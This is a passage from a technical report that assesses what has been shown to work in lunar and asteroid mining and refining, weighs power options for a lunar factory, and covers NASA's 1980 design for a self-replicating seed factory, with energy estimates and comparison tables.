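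## Mining and refining on the Moon and asteroids: what has been shown to work

The number of rounds a mine would need depends on how much of the equipment already works before the first ship leaves. Engineers rate equipment by NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principle) to 9 (the equipment has worked on a real mission). At level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions like those it will face.

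Collecting samples has reached technology readiness level 9. By a rough estimate, making oxygen from lunar soil is at level 5 or 6, and making metal from it is at level 3 to 5. Nobody has run the whole chain, from finding ore to making a part, off Earth. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) divides that chain into six stages, and past missions have covered little beyond the first three: mapping from orbit, close inspection and small-scale sampling.

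| Mission | Source of material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, six landings, 1969–72 | Moon | 382 kg |
| Three Soviet Luna probes, 1970–76 | Moon | 0.3 kg |
| Chang'e-5, 2020 | Moon, near side | 1.73 kg |
| Chang'e-6, 2024 | Moon, far side | 1.94 kg |
| Hayabusa, 2010 | Asteroid Itokawa | Under 1 milligram |
| Hayabusa2, 2020 | Asteroid Ryugu | 5.4 g |
| OSIRIS-REx, 2023 | Asteroid Bennu | 121.6 g |
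| MOXIE, 2021–23 | Martian air | 122 g of oxygen |

MOXIE, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover, is the only machine that has made a useful product from another world's material. It split carbon dioxide from the Martian air into oxygen and carbon monoxide, producing up to 12 grams of oxygen an hour at a purity of at least 98 per cent. It drew about 300 watts, so even at its peak rate it used about 90 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen. The Moon and asteroids have no air to pump in, so a plant there would have to dig up its raw material.

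### Prospecting

Ice is probably the most valuable lunar ore, because it yields hydrogen as well as oxygen. Some crater floors near the south pole are as cold as −203 °C and have had no sunlight for billions of years (The Business Times, *China hunts for lunar ice in one of solar system's coldest places*). The best direct measurement of how much ice they hold dates from 2009, when NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into a crater called Cabeus and analysed the plume. Water made up 5.6 per cent of the material, give or take 2.9, but the impact sampled only one spot in one crater. Ye Peijian, a senior Chinese space scientist, says nobody has definitively located and fully evaluated the ice (The Brighter Side of News, *China's Chang'e-7 targets the Moon's South Pole*).

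The concentration matters because a plant that heats icy soil to drive off the water has to warm all the soil around the ice too. Warming a kilogram of soil by 200 degrees takes about 0.12 megajoules, and turning a kilogram of ice into vapour takes 2.8, which gives:

energy per kilogram of water, in megajoules = 2.8 + 0.12 / ice fraction

Extracting a kilogram of water takes about 5 megajoules and 18 kilograms of soil if the soil is 5.6 per cent ice, 15 megajoules if it is 1 per cent ice, and about 120 megajoules and a tonne of soil if it is 0.1 per cent ice. Planners cannot determine by reasoning alone which concentration to design for.

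China's Chang'e-7 should supply some of the missing data, using a rover and a hopping probe that can carry a water analyser into dark craters. The mission was due to launch in August 2026, but CBS News' *China postpones Chang'e-7 moon launch as mission fails to meet launch conditions* reports that officials called it off for the year. Kovac's *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 mission to find water on the moon* gives 2027 as the new date. Yeniçağ's *Ay yarışında tarihi erteleme* estimates a launch in February or March and a landing around June, after the probe surveys the surface from orbit for 90 days.

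NASA's VIPER rover, which has a one-metre drill for finding ice, is supposed to travel on a Blue Origin lander. The company's New Glenn rocket exploded in May and destroyed the launch site, which put the first cargo lander on hold, according to CNN's *The most complicated launch campaign ever*. Reuters' *Blue Origin pushes New Glenn rocket launch to January, sources say* reports that the rocket will not fly again before 2027. A European drilling package and a Japanese-Indian rover should follow, and China plans to launch Chang'e-8 around 2029.

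These missions will sample a handful of places, too few to map an ore body. Wang Xiang, chief designer of China's lunar exploration programme, wants a prolonged survey before anyone starts using resources, according to Xinhua's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026).

A programme that needed to start quickly could skip most of that survey by using dry soil, which is well known from Apollo samples. The loose layer is 4 to 5 metres deep on the dark plains, or maria, and 10 to 15 metres deep in the highlands. *Metal Recovery from Lunar Regolith via Deep Eutectic Solvent Electrolysis* reports that the soil is 41 to 48 per cent silicon dioxide, 6 to 28 per cent aluminium oxide and 5 to 25 per cent iron oxide by weight, with up to 8 per cent titanium dioxide. Oxygen could come from these oxides, so uncertainty about ice need not delay the first oxygen plant, though it would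 delay a supply of hydrogen.

Telescopes provide much less detail about asteroids. Estimates made from Earth put the asteroid Kamo'oalewa at 40 to 100 metres across, but International Business Times' *China's Tianwen-2 Probe Reaches Earth's Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa* reports that the first close images suggest it is only about 20 metres across. Tianwen-2's images also cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's position from hundreds of kilometres to about one, according to Xinhua's *China's Tianwen-2 probe reaches target asteroid, starts scientific exploration* (2026).

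### Digging

A digger on Earth uses its weight to push a blade into the ground. On the Moon it weighs a sixth as much, so a light machine may lift itself instead of cutting. One solution is a pair of drums with small scoops around the rim, which rotate in opposite directions so that their sideways forces cancel. *Design and Development of a Modular Bucket Drum Excavator for Lunar ISRU* (2025) describes a prototype built for a Japanese research programme. NASA's version, a robot of about 30 kilograms, should be able to move up to ten tonnes of soil in one lunar day, which is about two weeks of sunlight.

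The excavator from Vermeer and Interlune would be several thousand times faster if it met its design rate of 100 tonnes an hour. The prototype can dig up to three metres deep, according to The Construction Index, but it has so far dug only on Earth.

Soil on other worlds has repeatedly surprised engineers, including two teams that had first tested their equipment on imitation soil. Chang'e-5's drill was meant to reach two metres into the Moon but stopped at about one. A probe on NASA's InSight lander was meant to hammer itself up to five metres into Mars, but the soil gave it too little friction, and after nearly two years of attempts the probe had barely buried itself.

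Asteroids are stranger still. When OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu in 2020, its sampling arm sank about half a metre into the surface, which resisted hardly at all, and the spacecraft had to fire its thrusters to back away. Kamo'oalewa presents the opposite difficulty, because it turns once in about 28 minutes. The outward push at its equator is:

(2π / 1,680 seconds)² × 10 metres = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ metres per second squared

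If Kamo'oalewa is as dense as ordinary rock, the outward push from its spin at the equator is nearly 20 times stronger than its gravity. A loose stone there would drift off into space, and a machine would have to grip the rock or enclose it. Baker (2026) reports in *Secretive Chinese probe snaps first photo of Earth's mysterious 'quasi-moon'* that sampling may prove harder than China planned. Any samples are due back in November 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Tianwen-2 Mission Aims to Unlock Mysteries of Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa* (2026).

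### Sorting

Refining is cheaper if a machine first discards useless material. Magnets can pick out the grains of metallic iron that meteorites have scattered through lunar soil, though these grains make up only about half a per cent of the soil. Magnets should work better on certain stony asteroids, where nickel-iron grains can make up a tenth or more of the mass. Other asteroids consist partly of clay, which releases water when heated to several hundred degrees. The company TransAstra wants to heat it with concentrated sunlight.

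Nobody has tried either method on an asteroid. AstroForge, an American start-up, came closest with Brokkr-1, a small refinery that it launched into Earth orbit in 2023 but never managed to switch on. It lost contact with its second spacecraft, Odin, after launch in February 2025. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) reports plans for a flight that needs no commands from the ground. AstroForge also intends to send a probe called DeepSpace-2 to meet an asteroid, and its website lists both late 2026 and 2027 as the launch date. Karman+, another American start-up, said in 2025 that it aimed to launch its first asteroid mission in 2027.

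### Extracting oxygen

Oxygen makes up more than 40 per cent of lunar soil by weight, bound to silicon and metals. Most methods of freeing it end with electrolysis, in which a current separates the elements. Each molecule of oxygen needs four electrons, so the energy depends only on the voltage if nothing goes to waste:

energy per kilogram of oxygen, in megajoules = 12.1 × voltage

Splitting water takes at least 1.23 volts, which gives the minimum of 14.8 megajoules in *Terraforming Mars* (2026). Real equipment needs about 25.

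The oldest proposal is hydrogen reduction. Hot hydrogen reacts with the oxygen in ilmenite, an iron-titanium mineral, to form water, which the plant splits into oxygen and reusable hydrogen. *Feasibility Study For Hydrogen Producing Colony on Mars* (2021) estimates that a similar process would use 50 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen, assuming the plant heats 20 kilograms of rock.

Laboratory results are less favourable. In *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026), ilmenite yielded only 1.10 per cent of its weight as oxygen, and earlier tests on ilmenite-rich soil yielded 1 to 2 per cent. At these yields, a plant would have to heat 50 to 100 kilograms of material per kilogram of oxygen, which by the same arithmetic takes 90 to 150 megajoules. A 2025 model of the full process by Leger, Cowley and colleagues gives about 87 megajoules, including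 liquefying the oxygen. The method also suits only titanium-rich maria (*Lunar Resources*, 2014).

Carbothermal reduction works on almost any lunar soil. The soil is melted in methane gas, and carbon from the methane combines with oxygen from the soil to form carbon monoxide. A second reactor combines the carbon monoxide with hydrogen to make water and new methane. Sunlight can directly supply much of the energy. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes an array of seven mirrors, each 0.7 metres wide, that sends sunlight down optical fibres and heats material to 1,800 °C.

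The American company ORBITEC recovered up to 28 per cent of the soil's weight as oxygen and built a module that could make a tonne of oxygen a year, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024). The process lost at most 1.7 kilograms of carbon per tonne, so little carbon would have to be resupplied from Earth. In 2023 NASA ran the first half of the cycle in a vacuum chamber, using a laser in place of sunlight.

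Molten regolith electrolysis needs neither hydrogen nor carbon. The plant melts the soil at about 1,600 °C and passes a current through it, so that oxygen bubbles off at one electrode and liquid metal collects at the other. *Emerging Chemical and Biological Materials Technologies in the Extraplanetary Environment* explains that a crust of solidified soil protects the walls. The main problem is the electrodes, since few materials survive hot oxygen and molten rock for long.

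The molten-salt process runs cooler, at around 900 °C. *Electrolysis in reduced gravitational environments* describes how the salt, calcium chloride, carries oxygen out of the solid soil and leaves metal powder behind. The European Space Agency opened a laboratory plant of this kind in 2020. The process would work on soil from the highlands as well as the maria, but the Moon has very little chlorine, so a lunar plant would have to recover nearly all its salt.

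| Method | Soil per kg of oxygen | Energy per kg of oxygen | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating soil with 5.6 per cent ice, then splitting the water | 20 kg | About 30 MJ | Laboratory tests on frozen imitation soil |
| Hydrogen reduction | 50 to 100 kg | 90 to 150 MJ | Field units on volcanic soil in Hawaii, 2008 |
| Carbothermal reduction | 4 kg | At least 60 MJ | Module rated at a tonne a year |
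| Molten regolith electrolysis | About 5 kg | At least 60 MJ | Laboratory reactors |
| Molten-salt process | About 2.5 kg | At least 40 MJ | ESA laboratory plant |

The energy figures are calculations, and the last three assume few losses. At 90 megajoules per kilogram, a plant making 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a year would need about 3 megawatts of continuous power.

Experiments with real lunar soil are far smaller. *In situ resource utilization of lunar soil* describes a system that uses the soil as a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into methane. The system also makes 2.3 millilitres of oxygen a minute, a rate of about 1.6 kilograms a year. A robot can run the whole process, including making the catalyst.

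### Metals, purity and finished parts

The same reactors produce metal, but rarely in a directly usable form. Hydrogen reduction yields about 3.5 kilograms of iron for each kilogram of oxygen, but the iron is left as specks embedded in titanium dioxide. Reactors that process molten soil produce a mixture of iron and silicon, and the molten-salt process turns highland rock into an alloy of aluminium and silicon. Separating these materials takes further steps that engineers have tested much less than oxygen extraction.

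In 2023 Blue Origin said it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, extracting silicon by molten regolith electrolysis and purifying it to more than 99.999 per cent. All the work took place on Earth, and the company released few details about yields or energy use.

Interlune is focusing on helium-3, a rare gas that the solar wind has implanted in lunar soil. It can sell for up to $20 million a kilogram, according to *Редчайший гелий-3 научились извлекать из обычного гелия* (2026). Interlune (2026) reports extracting helium-3 from ordinary helium on Earth at 99 per cent purity, with equipment that it intends to use on the Moon. Typical lunar soil contains about four parts per billion, so obtaining a kilogram would require digging about 250,000 tonnes, which would take 2,500 hours at 100 tonnes an hour.

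Heating that much soil to 1,000 °C would take about 28 megawatts throughout those hours, if the plant reused none of the heat. In a separate announcement, Interlune (2026) says that its mechanical method should use up to ten times less power. The company also made imitation lunar soil for testing by implanting, in about four hours, as much helium as the solar wind (the stream of particles from the Sun) delivers in nearly 15,000 years. The gas came out at the same temperatures as it does from Apollo samples, which suggests that the imitation soil is realistic but doesn't yet show that the harvester works.

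A camera for estimating how much helium-3 the soil holds is due to fly on Astrobotic's Griffin-1 lander. The lander was nearly complete in June but still faced environmental tests, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic showcases Griffin-1 lander ahead of environmental testing in California* (2026). An extraction test should follow in 2028. If Interlune succeeded, a few kilograms might count as first extraction because customers would pay for them, but helium-3 would not help build a factory.

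Making finished parts is the least developed step. Researchers have used lasers to melt imitation lunar soil into paving slabs, and astronauts on the International Space Station have 3D-printed plastic and metal objects from material sent up from Earth. Nobody has turned lunar soil into a working bearing, gear or motor.

### What engineers can learn only on site

Lunar dust grains are sharp because no wind or water has worn them smooth. During Apollo stays of up to three days on the surface, the dust wore through the outer layers of gloves and boots and spoiled the seals of sample boxes. The Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 probably overheated after soil fell on its radiator. Yet China's Yutu-2 rover has lasted more than six years on the far side, as Li and colleagues note. No machine has dug on the Moon for even a month, and Yutu-2 moves slowly and does not dig, so its record is little evidence of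 how long a machine that shifts tonnes of dust every day would last.

Large-scale metalwork in a vacuum is just as untested. Some metals, such as sodium and magnesium, evaporate from hot soil and coat nearby surfaces, which could foul mirrors and valves. Engineers could seal the furnace, but its doors would have to stay airtight through repeated loads of abrasive soil.

Low gravity is only a modest obstacle to splitting water on the Moon, though it makes bubbles rise more slowly and cling to the electrodes. *Predicting the efficiency of oxygen-evolving electrolysis on the Moon and Mars* (Lomax, Just and colleagues, 2022) reports that oxygen production fell by about 11 per cent in simulated lunar gravity, aboard aircraft flying steep arcs. It also reports that centrifuge tests above Earth's gravity may predict results below it, so engineers could do much of this work on Earth. Nobody has shown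 that these results hold for molten rock.

### The case against, and the reply

The historical record supports the sceptics. Li and colleagues describe Moon Express and Deep Space Industries, two early firms that failed, as premature ventures, and the newer firms have yet to mine anything. OSIRIS-REx cost over a billion dollars, or roughly $10 million per gram returned. Production would have to grow about ten-million-fold from MOXIE's 122 grams of oxygen to reach 1,000 tonnes.

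Most of the commercial argument does not apply in this scenario. Those firms needed to sell something to customers on Earth before their money ran out, whereas a government or rich company with robot factories could pay for ten thousand tonnes of lunar equipment without any sales. The chemistry is also old. Aluminium makers have used electricity to separate metal from oxygen since the 1880s. Most of the recent failures happened before extraction began, when a lander fell over or a radio stopped working.

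That last point is weaker than it sounds, because it means that extraction remains untested. Experience on Earth suggests that extraction would cause problems too. In the 1990s the engineer Terry McNulty compared how quickly about 40 new metal-processing plants reached their planned output. Plants using familiar methods generally reached it within about a year, while the worst group was still at about half its planned output after three years. Plants in that group typically had complicated new processes, little pilot-scale testing and ore that their designers did not fully understand. A lunar refinery would start with all three problems, so the sceptics are probably right to expect a slow start, even if they are wrong that the industry could never be profitable.

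### What capable AI could hurry

AI engineers could design every step in months, and with robot factories they could build and test hundreds of reactors in vacuum chambers on Earth. They could also search for electrode materials and sorting methods in parallel. Li and colleagues list the scarcity of realistic test sites among the main obstacles. Cheap robot labour would partly remove this obstacle by making large chambers and tonnes of good imitation soil affordable. The remaining work depends on how equipment wears, how real soil behaves, and which faults appear only when all the steps run together.

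These are rough estimates of the time needed on the Moon, assuming frequent launches.

| Step | Time on site |
|---|---|
| Prospecting | Almost none for dry soil near an Apollo site, two to six months for ice |
| Digging | Six to twelve months, mostly to find out what wears |
| Oxygen | Three to nine months |
| Usable, pure metals | One to two years |
| Metal parts | Six to twelve months once good metal is available |

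Digging and oxygen extraction can largely overlap, so commercially useful amounts of oxygen would probably come between one and two and a half years after the first serious landing. Reliable metal parts would take two to four years. The illustrative timeline at the start allowed one year for extraction, which is possible if most things go right. Asteroids would take longer because months of travel would separate attempts.

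Running wear tests on landers before transformative AI arrives could save a year or more of this. The tests need only a digger, a small reactor and a source of power, all of which would fit on landers that companies are already building.

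## Energy supply and power per kilogram in space

Once a lunar plant can turn soil into metal parts, how fast it can copy itself depends largely on its power supply. Energy payback time limits the growth of a plant just as it does that of solar panels, and so puts a floor under the doubling time:

minimum doubling time ≈ energy to make a kilogram of equipment / power delivered per kilogram of the whole plant

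The formula uses the mass of the whole plant because diggers, furnaces and robots add mass but generate no power. If a kilogram of equipment takes 50 megajoules to make and the plant delivers 1 watt per kilogram, the plant needs 50 million seconds, or about 1.6 years, to copy itself. At 100 watts per kilogram, it needs about six days. If every new machine started work as soon as it was finished, the doubling time would be shorter by the factor of 0.69 mentioned earlier, but a real plant also uses power for things other than copying itself.

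Both inputs are only illustrations. Aluminium smelters on Earth use about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram. On the Moon, based on the previous section's energy and yield figures, hydrogen reduction would take 26 to 43 megajoules per kilogram of iron, and molten regolith electrolysis at least 60 megajoules per kilogram of mixed metal. Scrap, motors, wiring and electronics push the total up, so 50 to 200 megajoules per kilogram is a reasonable range for finished equipment, though the upper end is a guess.

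### What a kilogram of power equipment delivers

Specific power is power output per kilogram of equipment. A NASA survey of small-spacecraft technology reports that solar-powered missions cluster around 30 watts per kilogram and that none exceeds 200. It is unclear whether these figures count the mass of the solar arrays or of the whole spacecraft. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a range of 30 to 165 watts per kilogram for deployed solar systems. For older hardware, *FIRI* (2007), a proposal for a space telescope, gives a design figure of 10.5 for the Herschel telescope's panels and over 45 for SCARLET, an array that worked in space.

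Electricity from a solar array usually has to pass through converters before a machine can use it, and the converters add mass. *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* (Maraqten, van Lynden and colleagues, 2026) adds the mass per kilowatt of the array to that of the converters. The fan-shaped array on NASA's Phoenix Mars lander delivered 112 watts per kilogram, or 8.9 kilograms per kilowatt. Converters of the kind intended for a lunar space station add 3.8 kilograms per kilowatt, which brings the total to 12.7, or 79 watts per kilogram.

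| Equipment | Watts per kilogram | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bare perovskite cells | 23,000 to 29,400 | Laboratory |
| Thin perovskite and silicon panel, no protective layer | Over 1,000 | Design |
| Successors to today's large arrays | 218 to 250 | Projected |
| Large arrays, such as Phoenix's | 100 to 112 | Flown |
| Large array plus converters | 79 | Calculated from existing hardware |
| 100-kilowatt lunar reactor | 6.7 | NASA's 2025 target |

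The laboratory cells come from a list in *High-Specific-Power Flexible Transition Metal Dichalcogenide Solar Cells* (2021), and the thin panel from *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026).

Bare cells produce more than 200 times as much power per kilogram as flown arrays, but most of that advantage would disappear in a finished array. *Organic and perovskite solar cells for space applications* (2017) attributes most of an array's mass to hinges and structure. If today's cells deliver 800 watts per kilogram, more than most commercial cells do, they account for only 1.25 of the 8.9 kilograms per kilowatt in the Phoenix array. Replacing them with weightless cells would raise the array's output from 112 to about 130 watts per kilogram.

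The larger gains would come from removing structure. A panel that robots unroll on lunar ground needs no hinges or motors, and it needs little to hold it down because there is no wind. The thin panel weighs about 0.32 kilograms per square metre, so 1,000 watts per kilogram is plausible there if the cells last. NASA's survey lists poor stability and radiation damage among the main problems with perovskite, and tests in orbit are recent. Japan's Ricoh put cells on a cargo spacecraft in October 2025 for two months of exposure. A factory would need cells that last for years, or would have to keep replacing them.

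### Sunlight from Earth to Mercury

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. These are approximate figures, in watts per square metre.

| Place | Full sunlight | Average over day and night | Length of darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny site on Earth, flat panel | 1,000 | 200 | About 12 hours |
| Orbit around the Sun at Earth's distance | 1,361 | 1,361 | None |
| Moon's equator, flat panel | 1,361 | 430 | 14.8 days |
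| Best ridges near the Moon's poles, upright panel that turns | 1,361 | 1,100 | A few days at worst |
| Mercury's equator, flat panel | 9,100 | 2,900 | 88 days |

Mercury gets on average 6.7 times as much sunlight as the Moon, ranging from about 6,200 to 14,400 watts per square metre over its elongated orbit. Solar cells lose efficiency as they heat up, however. Maraqten and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a panel's output falls with distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, which gives a panel at Mercury about 4.2 times its output near Earth.

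That assumes the panel survives the heat, and engineers have validated the cells on BepiColombo, the probe now orbiting Mercury, only up to 215 °C. Earlier probes tilted their panels away from the Sun or covered part of them with mirrors, which protects the cells but reduces the power they produce. Laboratory cells have worked at around 400 °C, but nobody has built them into a full panel for use near the Sun.

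### The two-week night

Supplying one kilowatt through a lunar night takes about 354 kilowatt-hours. *Orbital Data Centers* lists batteries that hold 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram, so storing that energy would take 1.3 to 2.4 tonnes of batteries, which is less than 1 watt per kilogram. Universe Today's *The 2030 Race for a Moon Reactor* calls such a battery bank prohibitively expensive to ship.

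The simplest alternative is to do the heavy work by day and stop at night. An equatorial plant with panels that follow the Sun would run half the time, which doubles the power floor but needs hardly any storage. But some equipment must stay warm at night. Even if that took only 5 per cent of the daytime power, the batteries would weigh 67 to 118 kilograms for each kilowatt of daytime load, several times as much as the solar arrays. A reactor that met NASA's 2025 target could supply the same night power with 7.5 kilograms per kilowatt of daytime load. A reactor would therefore be an excellent way to keep equipment warm at night, though a poor main power source for a growing factory.

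Hydrogen fuel cells could also work. At 50 per cent efficiency, they would use about 21 kilograms of hydrogen and 170 of oxygen to supply one kilowatt through the lunar night. A lunar plant would already be making oxygen, and daytime power could split the resulting water back into hydrogen and oxygen. The tanks would be heavy but simple to make from local metal. NASA's survey describes rechargeable fuel cells for spacecraft as still in development.

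Beaming power down from orbit would avoid the need for storage, but according to the same survey, wireless transmission is highly inefficient compared with cables. A satellite would have to collect several times the power that the plant received. Cables might do better near the poles, because a circle around the Moon at 85 degrees of latitude is only about 950 kilometres long and part of it is always in sunlight.

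An early factory would probably avoid most of the lunar night by settling on a polar ridge. The Sun stays near the horizon there, so panels have to stand upright, and each row shades whatever is behind it. NASA is already seeking industry's views on vertical solar arrays for the Moon, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA seeks industry input on tech goals for permanent lunar infrastructure*. A row one kilometre long and 20 metres high, with 30 per cent efficient cells, would deliver about 8 megawatts. That is enough for a first factory, but the well-lit ridges are few and small, so industry that kept doubling would have to spread to places with a full night.

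*Moon's Radiation Environment and Expected Performance of Solar Cells* (2010) estimates that cells on the Moon would lose 2 to 3 per cent of their output each year. In an industry that doubles every year or two, most panels would be new, so this loss would hardly matter.

### Reactors for the Moon

In November 2026 NASA asked companies to bid by 21 December for Lunar Reactor-1, which would supply 20 kilowatts. The agency wants it ready to launch by 2030 and able to run for at least five years on the surface. Kimani's *NASA Wanted a 100-Kilowatt Reactor on the Moon* reports that the winners will have 18 months to build and test a non-nuclear version, and that the real reactor will not run at power until it is on the Moon.

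The US plan for a lunar reactor has changed repeatedly. Power Magazine's *U.S. Begins Quest for a Lunar Nuclear Reactor* described a 2020 request for a reactor of at least 10 kilowatts, ready to launch by the end of 2026. NASA later paid for 40-kilowatt designs, then in August 2025 raised the target to 100 kilowatts with a mass limit of 15 tonnes. In March 2026 it shelved its draft scheme for partnering with industry (HigherGov, 2025). In April the White House cut the 2030 target to 20 kilowatts and moved the larger reactor into the 2030s. The first launch is now planned for about four years later than in the 2020 request.

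NASA plans to test a reactor in space on SR-1 Freedom, a reactor-powered spacecraft due to launch for Mars in late 2028. The craft weighs about 12 tonnes and its reactor would supply 20 kilowatts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sierra Lobo to build SR-1 Freedom Brayton power converter*. That is 1.7 watts per kilogram, though the mass includes engines, solar panels and three helicopters.

Russia and China aim to have a lunar power plant between 2033 and 2036 but have not announced its size. Fuel may delay the American reactor more than engineering will. The reactor needs uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which Kimani reports US suppliers cannot yet provide. Centrus Energy expects to begin new production in Ohio by 2029, but GAO warned that output is unlikely to grow fast enough. AI engineers could shorten the design work, but someone would still have to build enrichment plants.

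None of this would delay a solar-powered seed factory much. Lunar Reactor-1 could make about 13 tonnes of equipment a year if all its output went into manufacturing at 50 megajoules per kilogram. Larger reactors should deliver more power per kilogram, because the mass of the core and shielding grows more slowly than the power output. A robot factory could also use lighter shielding than a base with astronauts, or bury the reactor in soil.

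### Getting rid of heat

With no air or water to carry its waste heat away, a plant has to radiate it:

heat radiated per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

A radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 (a perfect radiator has 1) sheds about 630 watts per square metre from each side at 60 °C (333 kelvin). A megawatt of computer chips running at that temperature would therefore need about 800 square metres of two-sided panel. A molten-salt reactor at 900 °C could shed a megawatt from about 5 square metres, and a smelter mainly needs to retain heat.

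The radiators needed to cool chips can weigh more than the power supply. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016), a study of using lasers against asteroids, estimates about 25 kilograms per kilowatt for radiators and about 7 for solar arrays. Adding such radiators to Maraqten and colleagues' array and converters brings the total to about 38 kilograms per kilowatt, or 27 watts per kilogram. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes reducing this mass by spreading the chips over the back of the solar panels. A dark, flat panel facing the Sun at Earth's distance and radiating from both sides settles at about 65 °C, cool enough for chips to work.

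Cooling is harder on the Moon by day. Near the equator, the ground reaches about 120 °C at noon and gives off about twice as much heat per square metre as a 60 °C radiator. An upright radiator there would absorb nearly as much heat as it gave off, so it would have to lie flat, facing the sky and shaded from the Sun. This is another reason to keep chip-making and computing near the poles at first, or in orbit.

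Reactors have large radiators for a different reason. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but it reduces the temperature difference that drives the engine. The smallest radiator for an ideal engine runs at three-quarters of the heat source's temperature in kelvin. The engine then turns only a quarter of the heat into electricity, so the radiator has to shed three kilowatts of heat for every kilowatt of electricity the engine delivers.

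### Solar cells made from lunar soil

More than 90 per cent of the material in a silicon solar cell is available on the Moon, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction*. The paper describes a cell with a base of lunar glass, a layer of silicon between aluminium electrodes and an anti-reflective coating of titanium dioxide. Cells made on site might be only 5 to 10 per cent efficient because manufacturing would be hard to control, and radiation and daytime heat could cut that by a further 30 per cent. Cells of high-quality thin silicon could reach about 25 per cent, but making them requires much better equipment.

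Nobody has made a solar cell on the Moon, so the mass of a finished panel is a guess. With 5 kilograms of glass and frame per square metre, the poorer cells would deliver 10 to 20 watts per kilogram in full sunlight, after losses. If making such a panel took 50 megajoules per kilogram, it would generate that much energy in one to two months of continuous sunlight.

This holds only if the silicon is thin. On Earth, making a kilogram of silicon wafers takes about 1,000 megajoules. A layer 10 micrometres thick would add about 23 megajoules per square metre, whereas a standard wafer would add about 350, more than doubling the energy needed to make the panel.

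Panels that combine local and imported materials may work sooner. In 2025 Felix Lang and colleagues at the University of Potsdam made perovskite cells on glass melted from simulated lunar soil, and reached about 10 per cent efficiency. The perovskite layer weighs about 2 grams per square metre, so one kilogram of perovskite brought from Earth could supply panels producing some 68 kilowatts. The electrodes and any protective layers would add to the cargo, and the durability problem remains, but the heavy part of the panel would be glass made on the Moon, and glass is among the easiest things to make from lunar soil.

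### When local power takes over

Early on, sending power equipment from Earth is easy. A 10-megawatt plant, the size assumed in the illustrative timeline, needs about 130 tonnes of solar arrays and converters at 79 watts per kilogram, which would take two Starship landings. Reactors with the same output that met NASA's 2025 target would weigh 1,500 tonnes and take 15 landings.

Panel-making machinery takes longer to become worth launching. If local panels deliver 10 watts per kilogram, the machinery has to make about eight times its own mass in panels to match the power of arrays launched from Earth in its place. That takes eight months if it makes its own mass in panels every month, or eight years if it does so every year. Launching thin panels that deliver 1,000 watts per kilogram would raise the multiple to 100, so better Earth-made panels would speed up early growth and delay the switch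 to local ones.

Landing 1,000 tonnes of arrays and converters a year would add 79 megawatts annually. Matching that with locally made panels would require 7,900 tonnes of them a year, which would take about 12.5 megawatts of continuous power to make. A plant that could spare only a tenth of its power for panels would need about 125 megawatts in total. Local production would therefore start to add more power each year than launches once the plant's supply reached somewhere between roughly ten and a hundred-odd megawatts. Even the ceiling of 100,000 tonnes landed each year would add only 8 gigawatts annually, and reaching 20 terawatts at that rate would take 2,500 years.

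After the switch, the floor depends on local panels. This table assumes that power equipment makes up a fifth of the plant's mass.

| Power source | Floor at 50 MJ/kg | Floor at 200 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays from Earth, near-constant sunlight | 5 weeks | 5 months |
| Local panels, near-constant sunlight | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| Local panels, idle at night | 1.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Reactors at NASA's 2025 target | 1.2 years | 4.7 years |

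Planners short of power would devote more than a fifth of the mass to panels. If panels made up half the mass and equipment took 50 megajoules per kilogram to make, the minimum doubling time with locally made panels would fall to about four months in near-constant sunlight, or about eight months if work stopped at night. Even quite poor lunar panels could therefore support one doubling a year if equipment takes little energy to make, but doubling every three months would require lighter or more efficient panels, or a sunnier place than the Moon.

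## Factories in space that copy themselves

Power limits how quickly a lunar factory could double, but to copy itself the factory also needs a supply of every kind of part it contains. In the 1940s, John von Neumann imagined a machine that copies itself from a sea of spare parts by following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any the tape doesn't call for, and builds a second machine from the rest. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

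Von Neumann's machine reads the tape while it builds and then duplicates the tape, so the tape never has to describe itself. This resolved an old objection that a machine able to copy itself must contain a description of itself, which must contain a description of that description, and so on without end.

The parts in his sea are ready-made, however. In the summer of 1980, a team met in California and tried to design a factory that would start from lunar soil instead. It published the result in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

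### NASA's 100-tonne seed

The team's factory begins as a seed of about 100 tonnes, a mass the team thought NASA could foreseeably land. Some robots pave a platform with slabs made from melted soil while others unpack the machinery. Chemical plants separate the soil into elements, other machines cast parts and cut them with lasers, and robots assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) |
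|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 15 to 76 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Part-making machines | 0.1 to 20 |
| Assembly, transport, computers and the rest | 9 to 10 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

Most of the uncertainty is in the chemistry. The computing estimates are badly out of date. The team allowed 2.2 tonnes for computers with about 34 gigabytes of memory in total, less than a phone can now store.

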